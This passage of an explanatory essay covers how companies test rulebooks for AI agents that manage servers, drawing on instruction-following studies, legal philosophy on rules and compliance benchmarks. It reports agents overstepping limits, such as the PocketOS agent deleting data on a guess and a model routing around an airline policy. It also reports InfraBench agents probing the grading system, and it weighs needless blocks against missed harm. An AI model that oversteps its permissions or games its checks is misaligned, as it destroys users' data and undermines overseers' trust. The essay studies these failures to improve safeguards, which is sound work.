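| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

Some of this decline would happen even if the model followed each rule as reliably as before. If a model obeys each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it obeys all n rules with probability pⁿ. Claude Sonnet 5's result for 10 rules implies a p of about 99.4%, which would give it about a 77% chance of obeying all 40 rules. The measured rate was 23.8%, so the model also followed individual rules less reliably, even though the longer lists contained a larger share of easy rules. Formatting the rules as bullets, prose or a table made no consistent difference.

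*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews similar studies. In one from 2025, the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 simple instructions. Another used instruction documents from real agent applications, and the best model completely followed fewer than 30% of them. A third, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), changed only the number of instructions and found that compliance declined steadily as instructions were added, even with as few as ten. Companies that use a model to check compliance may also overestimate it. In the same study, a judging model reported that 65.7% of answers followed all ten instructions, while software found that 21.3% did.

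These results exaggerate the danger for a short rulebook, because an essay has to satisfy every rule at once, while usually only two or three of R1 to R6 apply to a tool call. In a 2026 study that Kutomanov describes, adding a demanding task hardly affected how well the model followed prohibitions, and most affected how well it met requirements due at the end of an answer. An agent should therefore follow "never delete a production volume" more reliably than "list what you deleted when you finish". However, an agent's prompt usually contains tool descriptions and style instructions as well as safety rules, and compliance also falls as a conversation gets longer. By the end of 50-turn conversations, models followed a single constraint more than 11% less accurately, and several at once more than 38% less accurately.

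Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% or more, but repeating every instruction would make the prompt even longer. A company could instead show the model only the rules that apply to the current task, but it might leave out one that matters. Enforcing rules with a gate removes the need for the model to recall them, but agents then complete fewer requests, as happened in the Redpanda trial.

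A company can also delete rules it no longer needs, which is easier if each rule has an expiry date. The agencies recommend expiry timers for authority that one agent passes to another, and they also work for a temporary freeze or a workaround for an old fault. A rule could expire while it is still needed, so for R1 the date should prompt a review and leave the rule in force until someone decides to remove it. This case for expiry dates is based on reasoning rather than measurements.

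### How people respond to strict rules

When a safety rule slows staff down, they have a reason to weaken it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of respondents said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee sometimes turned off permission checks, complaining that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read none of what the agent produced. People tend to understate their carelessness, so the true figures may well be higher.

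The survey doesn't establish that strict rules caused this behaviour, since deadlines and growing trust in the agent also contributed. The link is clearer in individual cases, such as the Cursor user who turned off delete protection and later lost most of a project. The evidence for organisations is weaker, because the agencies' example of a purchasing agent with too much access is hypothetical.

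A strict safety rule can stop fewer harmful actions than a milder one if it blocks so many harmless actions that staff often switch it off. In an invented example, the strict rule catches 95% of harmful actions when it is on, but staff switch it off half the time. If harmful actions are equally likely whether the rule is on or off, it stops 47.5% of them. A milder rule that catches 80% and is off only 5% of the time stops 76%. The strict rule does better only if staff leave it on more than 80% of the time.

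A company that measures its safety rules only while they are switched on will miss how often people bypass them. It should log each time someone disables a check or widens a permission, and treat frequent exceptions as a sign that the rule needs rewriting. Someone has to read that log, and staff who expect blame for an exception may find ways to avoid logging it.

In the survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over what agents may do or use. One said that confining agents to chosen folders and tools would remove the need to watch them constantly. Finer permissions take longer to set up, and a busy team may grant full access instead. A compromise that takes less work is to let exceptions expire automatically. If the Cursor user's delete protection had turned back on after an hour, it might have been active when the agent deleted the project. The same timer could cut off an engineer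 halfway through a long repair, so the agent should warn them before it runs out.

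## How is a rulebook tested against its stated purposes?

Suppose the invented company's logs show that its agent obeyed R1 to R6 all year. The company still wouldn't know from those logs whether customers had lost data. Testing whether obeying the rules achieves their purposes requires a different test from checking whether the agent obeys them.

| | The outcome serves the purposes | The outcome defeats a purpose |
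|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys the rules | It snapshots an old staging volume to a separate service, then deletes the volume | It deletes `staging-09`, which the billing service needs |
| The agent breaks a rule | It restarts a dead service at 3 a.m. without approval, and the service recovers | It deletes the customer database without asking |

A compliance test would pass the deletion of `staging-09` and fail the restart. The company could learn the most about its rules from these two cases.

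### A rule and the reason behind it

Legal philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, often using one example. In 1958 H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart thought such a rule had a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles and roller skates. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but if the ban exists to keep visitors safe, a purpose that Decision Science News suggests, there is no reason to apply it to a truck on a pedestal.

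According to Frederick Schauer's article *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), a rule is a generalisation, so it can cover too much or too little relative to its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book-length account, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), notes that he doesn't regard such rules as defective. When a bad case turns up, someone still has to decide whether to keep the rule or revise it.

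R1 is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others, so it causes both needless blocks and misses. It blocks a harmless change to a production log setting, but it doesn't apply to `staging-09` because of the label.

Clearer wording solves only part of the problem. Schauer distinguishes cases where a rule's language is uncertain from cases where the language is clear but the result is bad. Asking several models to interpret R1 may expose uncertain language, but it can miss clear rules that produce bad results. The models could all agree that R1 doesn't cover a volume labelled "staging", and the billing service would still fail.

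### Should an agent follow an imperfect rule?

Schauer argues that someone who sets a rule aside to serve its purpose may be wrong about the case, even when the rule seems to make no sense there. Rules produce some bad results, but so do people who depart from them with good intentions. He asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. Each of the six may look avoidable afterwards, but a decision-maker with the power to avoid them also has the power to make the ten mistakes of the second procedure. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

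Schauer's other argument is about authority. A police officer who needs a court order to tap a phone may have good reason to think that one unauthorised tap would prevent serious crimes. Schauer is reluctant to let the officer make the exception, even if it would be the best thing to do in that case, because applying a rule and revising it are different jobs. R1 gives decisions about production to an engineer, so an agent that skips R1 whenever approval seems unnecessary is making the engineer's decision itself.

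The case against strict rule-following is clearest at 3 a.m., when obeying R1 can leave a dead service down for hours. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Schauer is answering, objects to judges becoming the instruments of immoral results. Counting mistakes also treats them as equal, although losing six databases is far worse than ten unnecessary restarts. Some philosophers would have the decision-maker weigh the value of having a rule in each case, as one reason among others. Schauer answers that people who do this may underestimate their own chance of error. His sympathy for both sides of the park debate does not persuade everyone. A reviewer for Jotwell began Schauer's 2008 article convinced that Hart was right and finished it agreeing with Fuller.

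Schauer thinks that whether rules are worth following depends on the setting and on the mistakes that decision-makers there are likely to make. He describes American law as a compromise in which officials apply the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to.

For an AI agent, the compromise can reasonably allow extending a prohibition more readily than making exceptions to it. Schauer observes that letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the rule to bears and pigs, though he adds that this depends on which errors one fears more. For an agent that can erase volumes, making an exception is usually the larger assertion. Declining a permitted deletion because the volume looks important wastes a little time, but carrying out a forbidden one because the rule looks pointless may destroy the only copy of someone's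 data. The company could therefore let its agent be stricter than the prohibitions but never laxer, and have it report any rule that seems wrong. This doesn't work for duties, since an agent that declines a restart required by R2 prolongs the outage.

### Counting misses and needless blocks

Schauer's six and ten are illustrations, but a company can measure its own figures:

1. Collect a varied set of actions from logs, trials, hazard analysis and replays of past accidents.
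2. Label each action by whether it would defeat P1, P2 or P3, without consulting the rules.
3. Run every action through the gate and compare its decisions with the labels.

The labels have to be independent of the rules. If someone marks deletions as harmful because R3 forbids them, R3 will look perfect even if some of those deletions were harmless.

In an invented test, the company labels 1,000 actions and finds that 40 are harmful.

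| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules stop it | 30 | 96 | 126 |
| The rules let it through | 10 | 864 | 874 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Miss rate = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

Needless-block rate = 96 ÷ 960 = 10%

Share of blocks that are justified = 30 ÷ 126 ≈ 24%

Staff mostly notice the blocks, and because about three in four blocks are needless, they may well conclude that the rules are useless, even though the rules stop three-quarters of the harm. The share of justified blocks also depends on how common harmful actions are. If only 4 in 1,000 actions were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, about 3 of 103 blocks would be justified, or 3%. A test set with a higher share of harmful actions than daily use therefore understates the share of blocks that will be needless in practice.

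The 25% is a rough figure, because it rests on only 40 harmful actions. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%.

If the company only counted mistakes, as in Schauer's comparison, it would drop its rules. With them it makes 106 mistakes (10 misses and 96 needless blocks), and without them it would make 40. But the choice depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose a needless block wastes $20 of an engineer's time, and the company is also considering a looser rulebook that stops 20 of the harmful actions and only 19 of the harmless ones.

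| Cost of one miss | No rules | Current rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2,000 | $2,420 | $1,380 |
| $100 | $4,000 | $2,920 | $2,380 |
| $10,000 | $400,000 | $101,920 | $200,380 |

The current rules are better than no rules if allowing an action that should be blocked is more than 3.2 times as bad as blocking one needlessly. They are better than the looser rules if it is more than 7.7 times as bad. So the same rulebook could be too strict for restarts in staging but about right for deletions.

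Averaging the harm from mistakes can hide the most serious one. If nine of the ten mistakes are needless staging restarts and the tenth is the deletion of the customer database, the company should review the deletion separately, whatever the total harm.

If an ask rule holds an action for 20 minutes until an engineer approves it, the action isn't blocked, but the delay is still a drawback, so the company should record it separately. Failures to act are harder to test because they don't appear in a list of actions. To test R2 and R5, the company also has to list situations, and label doing nothing as harmful where it would prolong an outage or push storage over budget. Millstone and colleagues' measure of allowed work finished safely catches some of these failures, since an agent that never acts scores zero on it.

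### How compliance benchmarks are built

Most published tests of rule-following measure whether an agent obeys the rules. The airline, retail and telecom tasks used to test NOMOS come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which builds its telecom tasks from small faults in a simulated phone. Each fault has a function that creates it (such as turning on airplane mode), the tool calls that fix it, and a condition that must hold at the end (such as the phone having service). Software combines the faults into 2,285 tasks and confirms that each task's full solution works and that no partial solution does. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks.

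The telecom tasks are graded only by their final state. This makes scoring reliable, but an agent that skips a required safety check and repairs the phone still gets full credit. Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customers had an error rate of 16% in the telecom tasks, including critical errors at a rate of 6%. In the older retail tasks, those rates were 40% and 12%.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, built a system that writes tests from a manual and examines the agent's whole sequence of tool calls. It works in four stages:

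1. The system divides the manual into linked passages and picks a few. A language model, GPT-5.4, turns them into a task with specific names and numbers.
2. The model writes checks for the task. A check can require a call, forbid one, or say that one call must come before another.
3. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages, which states what must be true before each tool may run and what the tool changes.
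4. A solver searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree. A language model decides which of them is wrong and repairs it, for up to five rounds. A person can settle whatever remains.

In one task, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The agent should check the inventory and then assign someone in the warehouse to fetch it. The first set of checks required both calls but not in that order. The solver found a sequence that assigned the warehouse worker first, which passed the checks but violated the world model, so the system added a check for the order.

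It also looks for checks that are too strict. Let W be the world model and c₁ to cₙ the checks. For each check cⱼ, the solver asks whether some sequence satisfies:

W ∧ (every check except cⱼ) ∧ ¬cⱼ

If so, the world model allows a sequence that fails only because of cⱼ. A language model then decides whether to remove that check.

The system generated 703 candidate tasks, of which 297 passed automatic validation. Anand and colleagues read those and kept 285. The tasks cover six subjects, including customer service, an aircraft cabin-safety manual of more than 16,000 words, and a guide to working as a doctor in a video game. The researchers found no case in which the model had made the same error in both the checks and the world model. This is reassuring, but the same model wrote both, and the solver can't detect a misreading that appears in both.

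Manual inspection found problems that the solver could not detect. One check required cookies for a diabetic patient, although another page of the guide listed several acceptable foods. Others required an exact match for the delivery address, so "United Kingdom" would have failed if the check specified "UK". The cabin manual also prohibits telling passengers about a bomb threat, but no useful check could express this rule, because forbidding all announcements would be too broad and forbidding one exact sentence would achieve nothing.

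Anand and colleagues then ran six models, most of them small, five times on every task. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required call that the agent never made, 20% a forbidden call, and 2% calls in the wrong order. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. In all five runs, Qwen3.6 looked up the details and left the order alone, while two smaller models tried to change it almost immediately.

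Repeating each task gives a better idea of reliability. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 56.8% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once in five attempts on 71.0% of tasks, but all five times on only 45.2%. The last figure matters most for a company whose agent will do the same job every night.

### Why a high compliance score can't reveal a bad rule

A compliance benchmark treats the written rules as correct, so an agent scores well for following a bad rule. For τ²-bench's telecom tasks, a language model wrote the policy from the tasks and their solutions. An agent that follows the policy should therefore reach the expected solutions, but its score isn't evidence that the policy would serve real customers well. MANTRA compares two readings of the same manual, and two accurate readings will agree even if the manual's rules are bad.

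The invented company could turn R3 into a MANTRA-style check that `snapshot_volume` comes before `delete_volume`. An agent would score 100% on this check even if it stored every snapshot on the volume it was about to delete, so that the snapshots were lost with the data.

A low score can also mislead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, describes a case from the benchmark τ²-bench. Under the benchmark's airline policy, basic economy flights couldn't be modified, but passengers could change cabin. The model upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flight, which was allowed for tickets outside basic economy. This was scored as a failure because the expected response was a refusal. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any route to a modification.

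The low score pointed to a gap in the policy only because the expected answer reflected the airline's purpose more closely than the policy's wording did. Someone who saw only the score would probably have blamed the model.

### Benchmarks set in server operations

Tests in server operations tend to measure outcomes, which is closer to what the company needs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 jobs on real and virtual servers, such as recovering a crashed machine or setting up a storage cluster. It tested 18 combinations of agent software and model three times on each job, with a fresh start each time.

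Gao and colleagues checked whether agents' repairs worked immediately, whether they lasted, for example through a restart, and whether the agents cleaned up after themselves. Many benchmarks would check only that the service was working again. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on immediate function, 80.9% of those on durability and 38.9% of those on cleanup. Not every job had all three kinds of check, so the figures don't follow the same repairs over time. Still, a company that tested P2 only by checking whether the service came back would miss many of the problems left for its engineers.

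The researchers also had a language model review the agents' 16,511 commands for danger, and it flagged 27, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the grading system. The researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate. A failed check on the system itself, such as one showing that existing data is gone, proves that something went wrong. This distinction is useful for labelling because some alarming commands do no damage, while a command that looks routine can erase a database.

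InfraBench gives its agents full administrator rights and no rulebook beyond the instructions for the job, so it can't show whether any particular set of rules helps. The company could test this by running each job with and without R1 to R6 and comparing the outcomes. Other operations benchmarks have a different focus. Gao and colleagues describe SREGym as a test of whether agents can diagnose and repair faults in live cloud software, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) is about agents that overstep when their instructions are vague.

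### Who should label the harms?

The choice of labeller matters in the airline case because a passenger would call the changed flight good service, while the airline would call it lost revenue. Both are right about their own interests, so the benchmark's answer depends on whose purpose the test is meant to protect.

The people who wrote the rules know what they intended, but they are poor judges of the result if they work alone, because they tend to think of the cases they had in mind when writing. The invented company should involve people who would bear the harm: an engineer who uses staging, someone from customer support, and whoever pays the storage bill. The support worker may know that a half-hour interruption on the last day of the month does more damage than two hours on a Sunday.

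Two people should label each action separately, before either sees what the gate decided. Their disagreements are worth reading because many will be about the purpose rather than the action, such as whether P1 covers a customer's deleted drafts or whether P2 counts a service that responds but takes a minute to load. Whoever is responsible for the purposes should settle these questions and write down the answers.

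A language model can draft labels cheaply, but they can be too lenient, as Sufi found with tools whose actions are hard to undo. At a minimum, people should check every label on actions that delete data or involve production systems, and a random sample of the rest.

Each action's label should describe its actual effect, even if the agent couldn't have known it. An agent that deletes `staging-09` after reading an incorrect tag may have behaved sensibly, but the deletion is harmful and the rules allowed it. Some labels will also have to change when harm appears later, as with this deletion, which looks harmless until the end of the quarter.

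### Removing one rule at a time

To find out which rules cause the errors, the company can switch off one rule, run the same 1,000 actions again and count what changes. This table breaks down the invented results from earlier.

| Rule switched off | Harmful actions no longer stopped | Harmless actions no longer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (approval for production) | 9 | 52 |
| R3 (snapshot first) | 6 | 8 |
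| R4 (nothing new over 90%) | 0 | 21 |
| R6 (refuse unlisted tools) | 4 | 9 |

R2 and R5 aren't in the table because they are duties and block nothing.

R1 accounts for more than half of the needless blocks, so narrowing it would help staff most. R4 looks worse, because it stopped 21 harmless actions and no harmful ones. The company should still check whether the test included the accident R4 was written to prevent, such as an agent creating volumes until the disk is full. If it didn't, the lack of harmful actions stopped is little evidence against R4.

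The four rows add up to 19 harmful actions, but the rules together stopped 30. At least two rules blocked each of the other 11, so switching off any one of them made no difference. For example, deleting a production volume without a snapshot breaks both R1 and R3. A company that removed every rule that had no visible effect when switched off alone could therefore remove both layers of protection, so it needs to test switching off pairs as well. Six rules have only 64 possible combinations, but 30 have over a billion, so a larger organisation would have to concentrate on rules that cover the same tools.

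Like NOMOS's replays, recorded calls can't show what the agent would have done next. With R1 off, an agent might restart a service, find that this didn't help, and try something worse. A live run with R1 off would reveal that, but it should be done on a copy of the system and never in production.

MANTRA also examines checks one at a time when it looks for overly strict ones. But it tests whether a check disagrees with a model of the manual, while the company needs to know whether removing a rule lets harm through.

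### Staged trials and reviews after incidents

Recorded actions and copies never match live work exactly, so new rules should reach production in stages. The company could first have the gate record its decisions without enforcing them, while the existing controls stay in place. After a few weeks, engineers can label a sample of those decisions. Next the gate enforces the rules in staging, then on one minor production service, and finally everywhere.

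The company should decide before the rollout what would halt it, because choosing the limits afterwards makes it tempting to excuse whatever happened. It might stop after any permanent loss of data, or if needless blocks exceed 5% for a week.

Some problems will still appear only in live use. After an incident, the company should first establish whether the agent broke a rule. If it did, and the rule would have prevented the harm, the company should look at how it enforces the rule. If the agent obeyed every rule, the rulebook needs to change. Either way, the company should add the incident and several variations of it to the test set.

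A review that looks only at accidents will make the rules stricter every time. Before adopting a new rule, the company should check how many of the harmless actions it would stop. It should also review cases where someone broke a rule and things went well. If engineers keep approving restarts after the fact because the agent or a colleague couldn't wait, R1 probably needs an exception.

### What a clean record proves

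Suppose the agent deletes 300 volumes in trials and never loses any data. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. If each trial is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If an agent passes every trial, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. An agent that deletes 20 volumes a day with a 1% failure rate would lose data about every five days. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

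Trials are often less independent than they look. An InfraBench agent makes 36 attempts, three at each of 12 jobs. If all 36 succeeded, the same formula would give an upper limit of 8% on the agent's failure rate. But if an agent that succeeds at a job once always succeeds at it again, there are only 12 independent trials, and the limit is 22%. Likewise, 300 deletions of similar empty volumes provide almost no evidence about deleting a volume that production reads.

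No practical number of trials can show that a disaster will happen less than once in many years. The company has to make the disaster impossible instead, for instance by giving the agent a credential that can't delete backups. It can then test this barrier directly by trying to delete a backup with that credential.

### Testing P1 to P3

Testing a rulebook against its purposes requires measurable outcomes. In this invented example, the company has already amended R6 so that the agent can list volumes and page an engineer. It runs the trials on a copy of its systems.

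| Purpose | Main rules | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: No customer data is lost for good | R1, R3 | Delete 300 volumes of dummy data, then try to restore each one | The agent obeyed R3 every time, but 12 volumes were unrecoverable because their snapshots were stored on them |
| P2: Service returns within 15 minutes | R1, R2 | Cause 40 outages, half of them at night, and time each recovery | 18 of 20 recovered in time by day and 6 of 20 at night, when engineers were slow to approve restarts |
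| P3: Storage stays within budget | R3, R4, R5 | Fill storage to 92% on 20 occasions and track the cost | Storage stayed over 90% every time, because R3 and R4 prevented the deletions that R5 requires |

A compliance report on the first test would show a perfect score for R3, but the restoration test shows a 4% rate of permanent loss. That is the failure to fix first, because the company can recover from a slow restart or a large bill but not from a permanent loss.

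The obvious fix is to require a snapshot on a separate service. The company should then repeat all three tests, not just the first, because the extra copies could push storage costs over the budget in P3.
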